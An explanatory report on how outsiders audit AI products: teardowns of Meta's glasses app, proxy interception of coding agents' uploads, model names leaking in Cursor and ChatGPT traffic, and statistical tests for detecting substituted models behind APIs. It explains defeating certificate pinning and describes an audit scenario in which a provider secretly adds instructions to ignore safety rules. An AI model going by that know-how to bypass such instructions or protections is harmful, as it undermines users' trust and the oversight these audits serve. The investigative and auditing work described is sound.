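Eleven participants discussed whether keeping the data on the phone would change their attitude to the models. Five said it would, and six said it would not. One of the six would assume the worst until there was definitive proof of where the data went. Neither company had offered such proof, and the researchers' evidence did not provide it either.

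Eight of the 17 people who answered a survey two weeks after the last interview reported a change in their behaviour. Some had turned off the app's access to the camera, and one had uninstalled TikTok. These are small numbers, the participants were recruited through one university's mailing list, and the changes were self-reported. The study is better evidence that people did not know about the models than of how the wider public would react.

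### How NameTag was built to work

Meta's face-recognition system for its smart glasses, which the company called NameTag internally, raises the same questions about a model that had not yet reached users. Press reports and EFF's analysis describe how the app would process a face:

1. A first model looks for a face in the image from the glasses.
2. A second model crops and repositions the face. This step, called alignment, puts the eyes and mouth in roughly the same place in every image.
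3. A third model converts the face into a faceprint, a list of 2,048 numbers.
4. The app compares the new faceprint with those in a database on the user's phone.
5. If it finds a match, it displays an alert that it has recognised someone. If not, it saves the cropped face and its faceprint in a folder for later processing.

In most modern systems, engineers train the model on many photos until pictures of the same person produce similar lists of numbers and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. No single number in these lists stands for something like the distance between the eyes, although EFF describes the 2,048 numbers as representing the positions of a person's facial features.

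The usual way to compare two such lists is cosine similarity. It treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. As an example, take faceprints with three numbers instead of 2,048, and suppose the database holds (1, 2, 2) for a friend named Ana. The glasses then see two people:

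- The first has the faceprint (2, 3, 6). Multiplying the pairs and adding gives 2 + 6 + 12 = 20. The arrows have lengths 3 and 7, so the similarity is 20 ÷ 21 = 0.95.
- The second has the faceprint (6, −2, 3). The sum is 6 − 4 + 6 = 8 and the lengths are again 3 and 7, so the similarity is 8 ÷ 21 = 0.38.

With a threshold of 0.6, the app would report the first person as Ana and the second as unknown. With a lower threshold, it would recognise Ana more often in poor light but also mistake more strangers for her.

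False matches also become more likely as the database grows. If the system wrongly matched two strangers once in every 1,000 comparisons, a stranger compared with 200 stored faces would have about an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), assuming the comparisons were independent.

Faceprints are small. If each number takes four bytes, which is common, a faceprint takes about 8 kilobytes and a thousand take about 8 megabytes. A phone can easily store that many, and an app could send one to a server without noticeably increasing traffic.

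### What the NameTag tests established

The evidence about NameTag is strong for the lower steps of the ladder in the first section and weak or absent for the higher ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The code is present | Wired reported it, and EFF confirmed it by static analysis | Very strong |
| It works when invoked | A researcher added a face to the database, and the glasses then detected it | Good, but with no error rate |
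| It runs in ordinary use | A researcher cited by Engadget found no part of it running | Evidence against |
| Its output leaves the device | The same researcher found no biometric data going to Meta | No evidence that it does |
| Meta uses the output for a purpose | Internal documents and Meta's executives describe plans | Evidence of intention only |

The folder for unrecognised faces was one of the most alarming findings, because it would hold faceprints of strangers who had not consented. It belongs on the lowest step because The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* describes it only as a place where the app would have stored these files. If the system never ran for customers, their folders would have been empty. Anyone with a rooted phone and an old copy of the app could have checked.

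The researcher who added a face by hand went further than static analysis could. A convincing test of recognition must show a match for the person in the database and no match for someone else, because a system that matched everyone to that person would pass the first check without being able to tell people apart.

Adding a face by hand doesn't show how the system itself gets faces into the database. 9to5Google reports that the phone appeared to receive faceprints from Meta's servers. If so, Meta would have to create or hold faceprints itself, at least for some people. Meta declined to tell Wired whether it had already built such a database, and nobody could find out from the app alone.

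Researchers with a copy of the app from before the removal could still test the models by repeating West and colleagues' third layer on NameTag. They would feed it thousands of labelled faces and count the false matches for each group of people. A mistake by these glasses would attach the wrong name to a stranger, so the error rate would be worth knowing before any launch.

### The dispute over NameTag

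Meta said that it had been exploring an idea and that Wired had misled readers about it. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, declined to explain how NameTag would work because "the feature does not exist", The Next Web reported. According to Futurism, Stone also called the report "intellectually dishonest", and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called it "incredibly misleading". The company promised to announce any such feature openly.

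This point has some merit. No customer could turn NameTag on, and a reader who saw only a headline about face recognition on 50 million phones might have thought the glasses were already identifying people. Companies also build prototypes they never release, so the finished alert and working model don't show that Meta had decided to release the feature.

Wired argued that the project had gone well beyond an idea. The app contained libraries explicitly named for face recognition, three working models and the text of an alert. Meta also declined to answer ten questions before publication, though it could have answered them even if the project was only an experiment. They included how long the app would keep the faces of people it did not recognise and whether it would ever send those faces to Meta.

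The dates support Wired's view that the public needed to know. In February, The New York Times reported on an internal memo that proposed a launch when civil-society groups would be busy with other concerns. On 17 March, three US senators wrote to Meta with questions about the plans, according to *Senators Demand Answers on Meta’s Plans for Facial Recognition ‘Smart’ Glasses* (2026) from the US privacy-rights group EPIC. In April, Meta said that it was still "thinking through" the idea, although core parts of the system had been on users' phones throughout this time.

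"Exploratory" was therefore a fair description of Meta's decision about whether to launch, as far as outsiders could tell, but it gave a poor idea of how much Meta had built. The teardown revealed how much, which neither the leaked memo nor the company's statements had made public.

### The removal and what followed

Wired published its report on Thursday, 4 June. The next day, Meta released a version of the app without the recognition libraries, the process for running them, the alert or the folder for unrecognised faces. The Next Web reports that a few fragments remained, including a label in an internal menu and a link meant to open a recognised person's profile. Meta did not announce the change. *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026) reported it the following Monday. Stone told Wired that day that the feature was "purely exploratory" and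 that the company had made no final decision.

Meta did not say why it had removed the code or whether it had planned to do so before the report. One day is a short time to prepare and release a new version, so the work may have begun before the report came out. Meta could still have been reacting to the investigation, because Wired had sent it questions before publication.

The removal also made checking harder for anyone without an older copy of the app. A later search that found nothing would not show that Meta had given up on face recognition, because the company could keep developing it in internal versions or have the app download the models after installation.

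In July, Bosworth confirmed that Meta was still considering the feature. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports an interview in which he said that blind users' most common request was to know who was in the room with them. He described the request as "People I know. What people that I know are here?" A group for veterans with brain injuries had asked for something similar, to help them remember who they were talking to. Bosworth said the idea was to help users identify people they knew, without a central database of faces.

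These are serious reasons to build face recognition into glasses. Meta could have given them in June, when Wired asked whether NameTag was for people with impaired vision, but it did not answer. The reasons also fit much of the code, since an app that helps someone remember people needs a way to add new acquaintances, and saving unrecognised faces for later could be part of that.

The same design would still collect the faceprints of strangers who walk past. Meta could truthfully say that it had no central database while millions of phones each held a small database of faceprints. If Meta releases the feature, researchers can hook the function that adds a face and see where each faceprint comes from, how long the app keeps unrecognised ones, and whether anything happens to them when the wearer chooses not to name them.

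## Intercepting traffic to see data flows and model names

An app that uses AI on a server has to send requests to that server, and users can often read those requests with an intercepting proxy. This method can show what data the app sends, and sometimes the name of the requested model. It takes much less skill than hooking functions in a running app.

### How a proxy reads encrypted traffic

Apps usually encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind the "s" in "https". When an app connects to a server, the server sends a certificate, a file that links the server's name to an encryption key. Every device keeps a list of trusted organisations, called certificate authorities, and the app accepts the certificate if one of them has signed it. The app and the server then set up secret keys, and anyone between them sees only scrambled data.

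An intercepting proxy can get between them only with the user's help. With mitmproxy, a free program, it works like this:

1. The proxy creates its own certificate authority, and the user adds it to the device's trusted list.
2. The user directs the app's traffic to the proxy.
3. When the app tries to reach a server, the proxy creates a certificate in that server's name and signs it. The app accepts the certificate because the device now trusts the signer.
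4. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, to the real server.
5. The proxy decrypts each request from the app, records it, encrypts it again and passes it on. It does the same with the replies.

The user then has a log of each request's destination, time, size and contents, and of the server's status code, where 200 means the server accepted the request. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) set this up on a Mac with a few commands and no administrator rights.

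Some apps send part of their traffic around the proxy. Pye found in *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* that some components of AI code editors ignored the proxy settings. Pye therefore ran each agent in a sandbox that could reach the internet only through the proxy.

A proxy on the user's machine records only the traffic between the app and the servers it contacts directly. If the app sends a prompt to its maker's server, which passes it on to OpenAI, the user can't see the second transfer. An app can also add its own encryption before sending data, so that only the company can read what the proxy records.

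### When the app rejects the certificate

Interception is harder on phones. Since Android 7, apps by default ignore certificate authorities that the user has added, so researchers often need a rooted phone to add the proxy's authority to the system's list.

Some apps also use certificate pinning. The developer builds the expected certificate or key into the app, which then rejects any other, even one the device trusts. A researcher can often defeat pinning by hooking the function that checks the certificate, or by removing the check from the app's code. Pinning also protects users from criminals with a fraudulent certificate, so its use does not show that a company has something to hide. However, a company can pin only one connection, and a researcher who reads the traffic on the others may think they have seen everything.

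If decryption fails, a researcher can still see the timing and volume of the traffic, each server's IP address, and usually its domain name. This may be enough to show that an app contacts an AI company whenever the user opens a photo. It is much less useful for detecting small pieces of derived data, such as faceprints.

Traffic volume can also mislead. Before using a proxy on Grok Build, cereblab measured how much data one of the tool's processes sent, saw less than 1 MB, and wrongly concluded that large uploads were failing. A separate process handled the uploads, and some went directly to Google's servers, which the measurement did not cover. cereblab retracted the conclusion after reading the decrypted traffic.

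### What Grok Build uploaded

Grok Build is a command-line coding agent from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI. Developers start it in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and change history. Like other cloud-based agents, it has to send the code it reads to a model on the company's servers. In July 2026, cereblab tested version 0.2.93 to see what else it sent.

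The researcher planted files containing canaries, which are unique, made-up strings, and searched the captured traffic for them. The traffic used two channels, one for requests to the model and the other for uploads to storage.

| Test | What the researcher did | What the traffic contained |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Let the agent read a file of fake passwords | The passwords, unredacted, in a request to the model |
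| Volume | Ran the agent on 12 GB of random files that it never read | About 192 KB to the model and 5.10 GiB to storage |
| Unread file | Told the agent to reply "OK" and open no files | The whole repository, including the planted file and the history of changes |
| Repeat | Ran the unread-file test on unrelated code | That repository, including its own planted file |

In the volume test, Grok Build sent about 27,800 times as much data to storage as to the model, mostly in 73 pieces of about 75 MB each. The server accepted every piece. The researcher stopped recording while the uploads were still running, so the 5.10 GiB recorded is a minimum. Most of the uploads came after the account reached its usage limit and the service began refusing model requests, so they did not depend on the model answering.

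The researcher could not unpack those pieces, so the unread-file test matters more. In that test, Grok Build sent the repository as a Git bundle. Git is the standard tool for tracking changes to code, and a bundle is a single file from which it can rebuild a project. The researcher took the bundle from the captured request, rebuilt the project and found the planted file with its canary intact. The bundle held 47 files and four saved versions of the project. Saved versions like these could still contain a password that a developer had deleted months earlier.

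A researcher could easily have missed this. In an earlier check, cereblab searched the requests to the model for a file the agent had not opened and found no trace of it. The file was indeed absent from those requests, but a researcher who looked only there would have wrongly concluded that unread files stayed on the computer.

Grok Build had a setting called "Improve the model", which a user might expect to control such uploads. The researcher turned it off before the unread-file test, but the app still uploaded the repository, and the server's reply to the app still contained the line `trace_upload_enabled: true`. The setting controlled whether SpaceXAI could train on a user's data, not whether the company received it.

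Another user, commenting on cereblab's post, reported the same behaviour from an identical copy of the program. That user's log listed 339 repository snapshots queued for upload, and in one session the program had treated the user's entire home folder as the repository. The log shows only that the program queued the snapshots, so it is weaker evidence than the captured bundle.

### What the capture left open

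The capture did not show that SpaceXAI trained on the code or that any employee looked at it, and cereblab made neither claim. It also could not show how long the company kept the data. A status code of 200 means only that a server accepted an upload. The program's code and a file it had prepared for upload both named a Google Cloud storage bucket as the destination, which makes storage very likely. SpaceXAI later promised to delete the data it had retained, which removed most of the remaining doubt.

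The researcher also did not test files that a developer had told Git to ignore. Some reports claimed more than the evidence supported. Gergely's headline, *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, covers every file on the computer, but the captured bundles held only the files that Git was tracking and their history.

SpaceXAI has not fully explained why it collected whole repositories. Musk said keeping some data helps with debugging. Gergely replies that a project's history and passwords are no use for debugging, though the history could help train a model. Gergely still guesses that a few engineers wanted to make debugging easier.

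The company's privacy policy did say broadly that it might use customers' data to improve its models, but a developer who read it would not have learned that the tool copied a whole project, including files irrelevant to the task. The researcher found no description of the uploads in the installation script or the introductory guide, but had not searched all of the company's documentation.

### SpaceXAI's response

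The uploads stopped on 13 July, within days of cereblab's report. According to the security news site The Hacker News, cereblab ran the same version six more times and saw no storage uploads. The server's reply now contained `disable_codebase_upload: true`, which another developer also saw. SpaceXAI had therefore turned the uploads off with a feature flag on its servers. The upload code was still in version 0.2.99, so the company could have turned them back on the same way.

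Musk promised that the company would delete all the data users had uploaded. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) notes that customers had no clear way to verify the deletion and that the number of people affected was unknown. Developers whose passwords or keys were in the uploads would still have to replace them, since deletion does not undo any earlier access.

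SpaceXAI also pointed users to a command, `/privacy`, that turns off retention. The researcher tested it with the proxy and found that the command did not change what Grok Build sent. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* makes the same point about "zero data retention", which AI companies offer mainly to business customers. The code still reaches the company, and the customer has to trust the company not to keep it.

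On 15 July, SpaceXAI published Grok Build's source code. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) includes the announcement, in which SpaceXAI said of users who had disabled data upload that "this choice was respected". This seems to contradict cereblab's test, but it may refer to a different setting. The commenter who had confirmed the findings also found that a line in a configuration file blocked the repository uploads, even when other settings were meant to force them. If SpaceXAI meant that line, its statement could be true, although few users would have known to add it.

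The published code contained remnants of the upload system, including a function that now only returns an error. Because the code is public, outsiders can look for hidden uploads without a proxy, as long as the program users install matches the published version.

### What other coding agents sent

Grok Build appears to have been unusual in uploading repositories. The Hacker News reports that in cereblab's own comparison, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did not upload one. Google's Gemini also did not upload one while idle, but it reached a usage limit before the researcher could finish a realistic test.

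Checking traffic is worthwhile even when a company has documented what it sends. Cursor, for example, can index a project so that its AI can search the code. According to Arize, Cursor uploads the code in pieces, converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and discards the text. Gergely says the conversion happens on the user's computer and only the numbers leave it. A proxy could show which description is right, but not whether Cursor discards any text it receives.

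The broadest comparison is Pye's, done at the company Chaser Systems between July and September 2025. It covered seven coding agents: Junie, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, Zed, Copilot and Cursor. Each agent received the same tasks in a small Flappy Bird game written in Python. It explored the project, added a leaderboard that used a local database, and saved its work to GitHub. It then tried to upload a test report to a public site and read a file of cloud passwords outside the project.

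Where possible, Pye ran each agent three times: with telemetry off, with telemetry on, and with telemetry on but its servers blocked. Telemetry here means data about how people use a program, such as which features they choose. The table shows results for four of the agents.

| Agent | Telemetry when on | Content of its requests |
|---|---|---|
| Junie | 6 requests, each with a long list of events | The current file, paths of recently viewed files and the session's changes |
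| Gemini CLI | 8 requests | The project's file structure and any files the agent had read |
| Codex CLI | No separate telemetry found | Small requests, with less than a third of the data that Junie or Gemini CLI transferred |
| Claude Code | Almost 1,000 requests, 2.4 MB in total | The full history of the session, usually 200 to 300 KB per request |

The number of telemetry requests is a poor guide to how much data a company collects, because a program may send each event separately or combine hundreds in one request. Blocking requests can also change a program's behaviour. When Pye blocked Gemini CLI's telemetry server, the program made over a hundred more attempts to reach it and tried to send about 150 times as much data, probably because it kept retrying.

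A proxy also cannot check a company's promise not to train on customers' data. Codex sent the same requests to the same address whether or not users had set it to let OpenAI train on their code. Any difference was in what OpenAI did with the requests afterwards.

These tests used one small project and few runs, and the agent versions tested are now more than a year old. The tests are more useful as an example of how to compare agents than as evidence of what current versions send.

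The requests also contained the names of models that users had not chosen. Pye selected Claude Sonnet 4 in Junie, but the app also used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to summarise each step. Claude Code used a smaller Claude model for jobs such as checking whether a command needed the user's approval. The smaller models were doing side tasks, so this is not model substitution, but a user who picks one model may not realise that the app will send the code to several.

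### The Kimi name in Cursor's traffic

In March 2026 a model name in Cursor's traffic revealed something more important to the company's image: Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 and launched it on 19 March without saying so. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn had routed the app's requests through a proxy and found this identifier, which VentureBeat reproduces:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

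Anysphere makes Cursor, and "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from Moonshot AI. The letters "rl" commonly stand for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks it tries. "0317" is probably a date, two days before the launch. Cursor sold a faster version of Composer 2, which would explain "fast". The identifier therefore suggested that Cursor had trained Kimi K2.5 further.

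Fynn was able to see this only because Cursor had not yet blocked traffic interception for Composer 2. Cursor had blocked it for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon did the same for Composer 2. Anyone who tried to repeat the test after that would have found nothing, so the claim would have rested on Fynn's screenshot if Cursor had denied it.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the same day that the company had used Kimi, and the co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and described how the company had trained it.

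Fynn's description of Composer 2 as "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" understated Cursor's work. Before the reinforcement learning, Cursor had put the model through another long stage of training on a large amount of data, mostly code. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into Kimi and the rest into Cursor's own training, a split that could not be seen from the identifier.

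Robinson's point is fair, but the computing power used in training doesn't show where a model's abilities came from. Kimi could already write code before Cursor began training it, and the later training built on that. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor chose its base model partly by testing candidates' knowledge of coding, so the company thought the starting point mattered.

The omission also raised a question about Kimi's licence. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted a clause that requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Whether Cursor had to display the name depends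 on the terms of that arrangement.

Cursor has since been more open. Its product page for the model, *Composer*, says that Composer 2.5 is also built on Kimi K2.5 and that 85% of the computing power went into Cursor's own training.

### Why an identifier is only a label

Fynn's post advised Cursor to "at least rename the model ID", which the company could have done in minutes. A model identifier is text that the app sends to the server, and the server's owner decides which model each name refers to. If Cursor had used the name "composer-2-fast", the app would still have reached the same model, and Fynn would have learned nothing from the name.

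A model name that embarrasses the company is therefore much stronger evidence than one that matches its advertising. Cursor had no reason to put a Chinese competitor's name on an unrelated model, so the simplest explanation was that the name was accurate. If Fynn had found the advertised name, it would have been weak evidence, because a company that substituted another model would probably keep that name.

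A name can also stay the same while the model changes. Cursor says it trains Composer on real users' interactions and releases an improved version several times a day. Two people who use "Composer" on the same afternoon may be using slightly different models. To find out whether a label is accurate, researchers have to study the model's outputs, for example by fingerprinting.

### ChatGPT's safety router

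In the case of ChatGPT's safety router, users found a model name in data from OpenAI's servers. People who use a service through a website often don't need a proxy, because the browser decrypts the traffic and its developer tools can display it.

On 27 September 2025, a user on X reported that ChatGPT was passing some messages to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not announced. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), published the next day, covers 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. The technical data for some replies named the model as "gpt-5-chat-safety" and recorded that an "autoswitcher" had chosen it.

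Lex argued that the router reacted to any emotional or personal language, and cited two prompts as proof. GPT-5 answered the prompt "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered the prompt "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." Nexus was Lex's name for ChatGPT.

The comparison is suggestive, but Lex goes too far in calling the evidence "irrefutable". The second message added both praise and a name, so either could have triggered the switch. The messages also came at different points in a conversation, and the router may have considered what came before. All 48 exchanges came from one dataset built around the same persona, and Lex used another language model to parse them. The exchanges do show that the label changed for some harmless messages, but they don't establish the router's rule.

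The label also doesn't show what "gpt-5-chat-safety" was. It could have been a separately trained model, or GPT-5 with stricter instructions. The Decoder reports that users found a second name, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to handle requests for something illegal.

Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing in a statement that Willison quotes. Turley said it applied to "sensitive and emotional topics" and compared it to the existing system that sends difficult questions to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

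### Had OpenAI already disclosed the router?

OpenAI had announced something similar almost four weeks earlier, on 2 September. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company said it would begin routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Reece (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that this would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected", so anyone who read the announcement knew that ChatGPT would sometimes override their choice.

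Lex and The Decoder both contrast this announcement, which referred to "acute distress", with Turley's broader wording. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because the announcement gave acute distress as one example of a sensitive conversation. Still, a reader would not have expected a compliment to trigger the router. The announcement also gave GPT-5-thinking as an example of where messages would go, but users found a different name in the data.

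The phrase "previously undisclosed" in the title of Lex's analysis is therefore only partly right. OpenAI had disclosed the principle, but not when routing would begin or how readily it would happen. Users complained mostly about these omissions. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the model menu "basically UI theater". Others welcomed the idea. Reece wished OpenAI had introduced it sooner, arguing that a person in crisis should get the best available model.

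By October, the destination had changed or OpenAI was describing it differently. OpenAI (2025) said it had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models, and would now send them to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning. OpenAI named the model and gave a clearer rule but didn't define "sensitive", though a precise definition might also help people avoid the safeguard.

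OpenAI disclosed individual switches less consistently. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT did not notify users when it changed models. However, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes the notice "GPT‑5 was used to respond to this message" appearing while the menu still showed GPT-4o. The notice may have appeared only for some users or at certain times.

Turley also said that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. This is a weak check on a system that chooses a model for each message, because the question is itself a new message. It is probably an unemotional one, so the user's chosen model might answer it truthfully even if the safety model had written the previous reply. The technical data users found was more useful because it listed a model for each reply, but OpenAI could rename or remove those fields at any time.

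## Testing which model an API really serves

Language models generate text partly at random, but each model's replies show patterns, such as frequent phrases and typical lengths. With enough replies, an auditor can test whether those patterns match the advertised model's.

Most research on such tests concerns companies that host or resell other developers' models. These companies charge for the model they advertise, so they save money if they secretly serve one that costs them less to run or access.

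### The substitution problem

Suppose an auditor sends a prompt x to an API and receives a reply y. Four symbols are enough to state the problem:

- P is the advertised model's distribution. P(y | x) is the probability that this model gives the reply y to the prompt x.
- Q is the distribution of the replies that the API returns.
- S is the distribution of a substitute model.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of requests that the provider sends to the substitute, from 0 to 1.

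With partial substitution, the API's replies follow a mixture:

Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρS

The auditor sees only text drawn from Q and has to decide whether Q = P. The null hypothesis is that they are equal. A test can raise a false alarm about an honest provider or miss a dishonest one. Its power is the chance that it catches a real substitution. Judging a test requires both its false alarm rate and its power, because a test that never flags anyone has no false alarms but also no power.

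In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues let ρ, the share of queries sent to another model, depend on the prompt. ChatGPT's safety router works this way, although it is not a fraud: ρ is high for some emotional messages and presumably zero for most others. If none of an auditor's prompts trigger the switch, sending more of the same prompts will not help detect it.

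If ρ = 0.05 and the auditor sends 200 requests, the provider substitutes about 10 replies, usually between 4 and 16. The auditor can't pick them out, because the advertised model could have written almost anything that the substitute wrote. Any evidence has to come from a pattern across many replies.

Substitution is hard to detect when a provider swaps in another model for only a small share of replies. Suppose 30% of the advertised model's replies contain a bulleted list, compared with 50% of the substitute's. If the provider substituted every reply, the auditor would expect 100 lists in 200 replies instead of 60. The extra 40 would be obvious, because the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of only about 6.5. If the provider substituted 5% of replies (ρ = 0.05), the auditor would expect 62 lists and could not distinguish the extra two from chance.

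An auditor can detect partial substitution by sending more requests, but the number needed rises quickly as the substituted fraction, ρ, falls. Partial substitution shifts any average by only ρ times as much as full substitution would. The random error in an average is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of replies, so n has to grow by a factor of 1/ρ² to keep the shift equally clear against the error. In the example, about 47 replies would put full substitution three standard errors from the expected value. With ρ = 0.05, the auditor would need 400 times as many, or about 18,900.

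This rule applies to tests that compare averages or whole distributions. If the substitute sometimes writes things that the advertised model would almost never write, a few such replies may be enough to reveal the substitution, and the number of requests needed grows more like 1/ρ.

### Comparing two samples

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem its standard form. They treated it as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Their preferred measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It works like this:

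1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts and collects an average of 10 replies to each from the API, and as many from a trusted copy of the model.
2. For each prompt, the auditor compares the replies in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same token. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model writes. This count is the similarity, k.
3. The auditor averages the similarity between pairs of trusted replies, between pairs of API replies, and between pairs with one reply from each source.
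4. The MMD is the average for the trusted pairs, plus the average for the API pairs, minus twice the average for the mixed pairs.
5. The auditor shuffles all the replies, splits them into two new groups at random and recalculates the MMD, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the auditor rejects the claim that Q = P.

In symbols, with y and y′ standing for two separate replies to the same prompt:

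MMD = E[k(y, y′)], both from P + E[k(y, y′)], both from Q − 2E[k(y, y′)], one from each

Here E means the average. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour with four letters, and the test counts matching letters instead of tokens. The advertised model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "pink" 20%, while the substitute gives each answer half the time. The two words share no letter in the same position, so a pair of answers scores 4 if they are identical and 0 if not. Two answers from the advertised model agree 68% of the time, for an average score of 2.72. Two answers from the substitute agree half the time, for an average of 2, as do pairs with one answer from each model. With full substitution, the MMD is 2.72 + 2 − 4 = 0.72. With ρ = 0.05, it is 0.0018, which is 400 times smaller, consistent with the 1/ρ² rule.

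The test requires only text from the API, not log-probabilities (the model's figures for how likely each token was), which many services do not return. The auditor also needs trusted replies for comparison, usually from running the model's published weights on a machine the auditor controls.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77% against quantised or watermarked models. Quantising a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less computing power. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always distinguished two models except when both were from the Llama family, when its power was about 75%. The test also detected fine-tuning, or extra training, after one pass through a small dataset, even when the dataset was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

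Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven did not match the weights that Meta had released, and some were further from those weights than a completely different model would have been. The results are now dated, but they showed that the problem was real and could be detected for less than $1 per audit. The test could not show why the endpoints differed, and a software bug can change the output as much as a deliberate substitution.

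### Ranking one reply among many

A provider could notice an auditor who sends the same unusual prompt ten times and use the genuine model for those requests. The rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this by sending each prompt to the API only once. The prompts come from real users' conversations with ChatGPT, so they look like ordinary traffic.

1. The auditor sends 100 prompts to the API and receives one reply to each.
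2. The auditor generates 100 replies to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The trusted copy scores every reply. At each position, it lists all possible tokens from most to least likely and finds the rank of the token that the reply used. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a reply full of unlikely words scores high.
4. For each prompt, the auditor works out what fraction of the trusted replies scored lower than the API's reply. This fraction is r, with ties broken at random.
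5. The auditor tests whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API serves the advertised model, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. A substitute that prefers different words will produce too many high or low values. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

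Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, the very evenly spread values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.02. The values 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which would be suspicious.

This test also needs only text from the API, but the auditor must have the model's weights because the scores depend on its internal probabilities. Each audit takes 100 paid API requests and 10,000 replies generated on the auditor's own machine.

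Zhu and colleagues measured power at every share of substitution from 0 to 1 and averaged the results. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 against a 4-bit quantised version, compared with 0.21 for the MMD test. Against an 8-bit version, which stays closer to the original, both tests averaged about 0.05 or less, so they were nearly useless. Both did well when the provider secretly added instructions to ignore safety rules, a change that matters more to users than a slight loss of precision. The rank test averaged between 0.86 and 0.90 in that case.

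A test can mislead by picking up a difference in formatting. The MMD test flagged the Mistral 7B model on Hugging Face's commercial service every time, although the rank test usually passed it. The service omitted the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character one position to the left. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

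### Honest providers that do not match

A missing space is one of many innocent reasons why Q may differ from P. Providers choose the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. They may also block unlikely tokens, penalise repetition, quantise the model or add their own system prompt (standing instructions). Each of these choices changes the text, and providers often don't document them.

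The null hypothesis is therefore composite, meaning it covers many distributions. The auditor has to ask whether any legitimate way of running the advertised model could have produced the replies. The auditor must allow for more than one configuration to avoid accusing honest providers, but not for so much variation that the test misses real substitutes.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for distinguishing the effects of a provider's settings from those of partial substitution, where a different model writes some of the replies. Settings make all the replies in a batch somewhat more or less likely under the advertised model, while partial substitution adds a few very unlikely replies and leaves the rest unchanged.

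1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and receives one reply to each.
2. A trusted copy of the model reads each reply and calculates the surprisal of every token, which is −log of its probability. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has 6.9.
3. The auditor turns these into one score for each reply: z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √Σσₜ². Here sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, Hₜ is the average surprisal the model would expect there, and σₜ² is the variance.
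4. The auditor recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures, from 0.30 to 1.80, and keeps the temperature at which they add up closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that the whole batch shares.
5. The auditor counts the replies that still have a z above 3.
6. If the count exceeds a threshold, the auditor flags the provider.

For example, if the expected total surprisal of a reply under the model is 20, with a standard deviation of 4, and the actual total is 34, then z = 3.5 and the reply counts as atypical.

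To set the threshold, the researchers ran the same procedure on replies from their own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that batches of its replies exceeded only 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold. When they left out the configurations with repetition penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits of short replies, because that service applies such a penalty.

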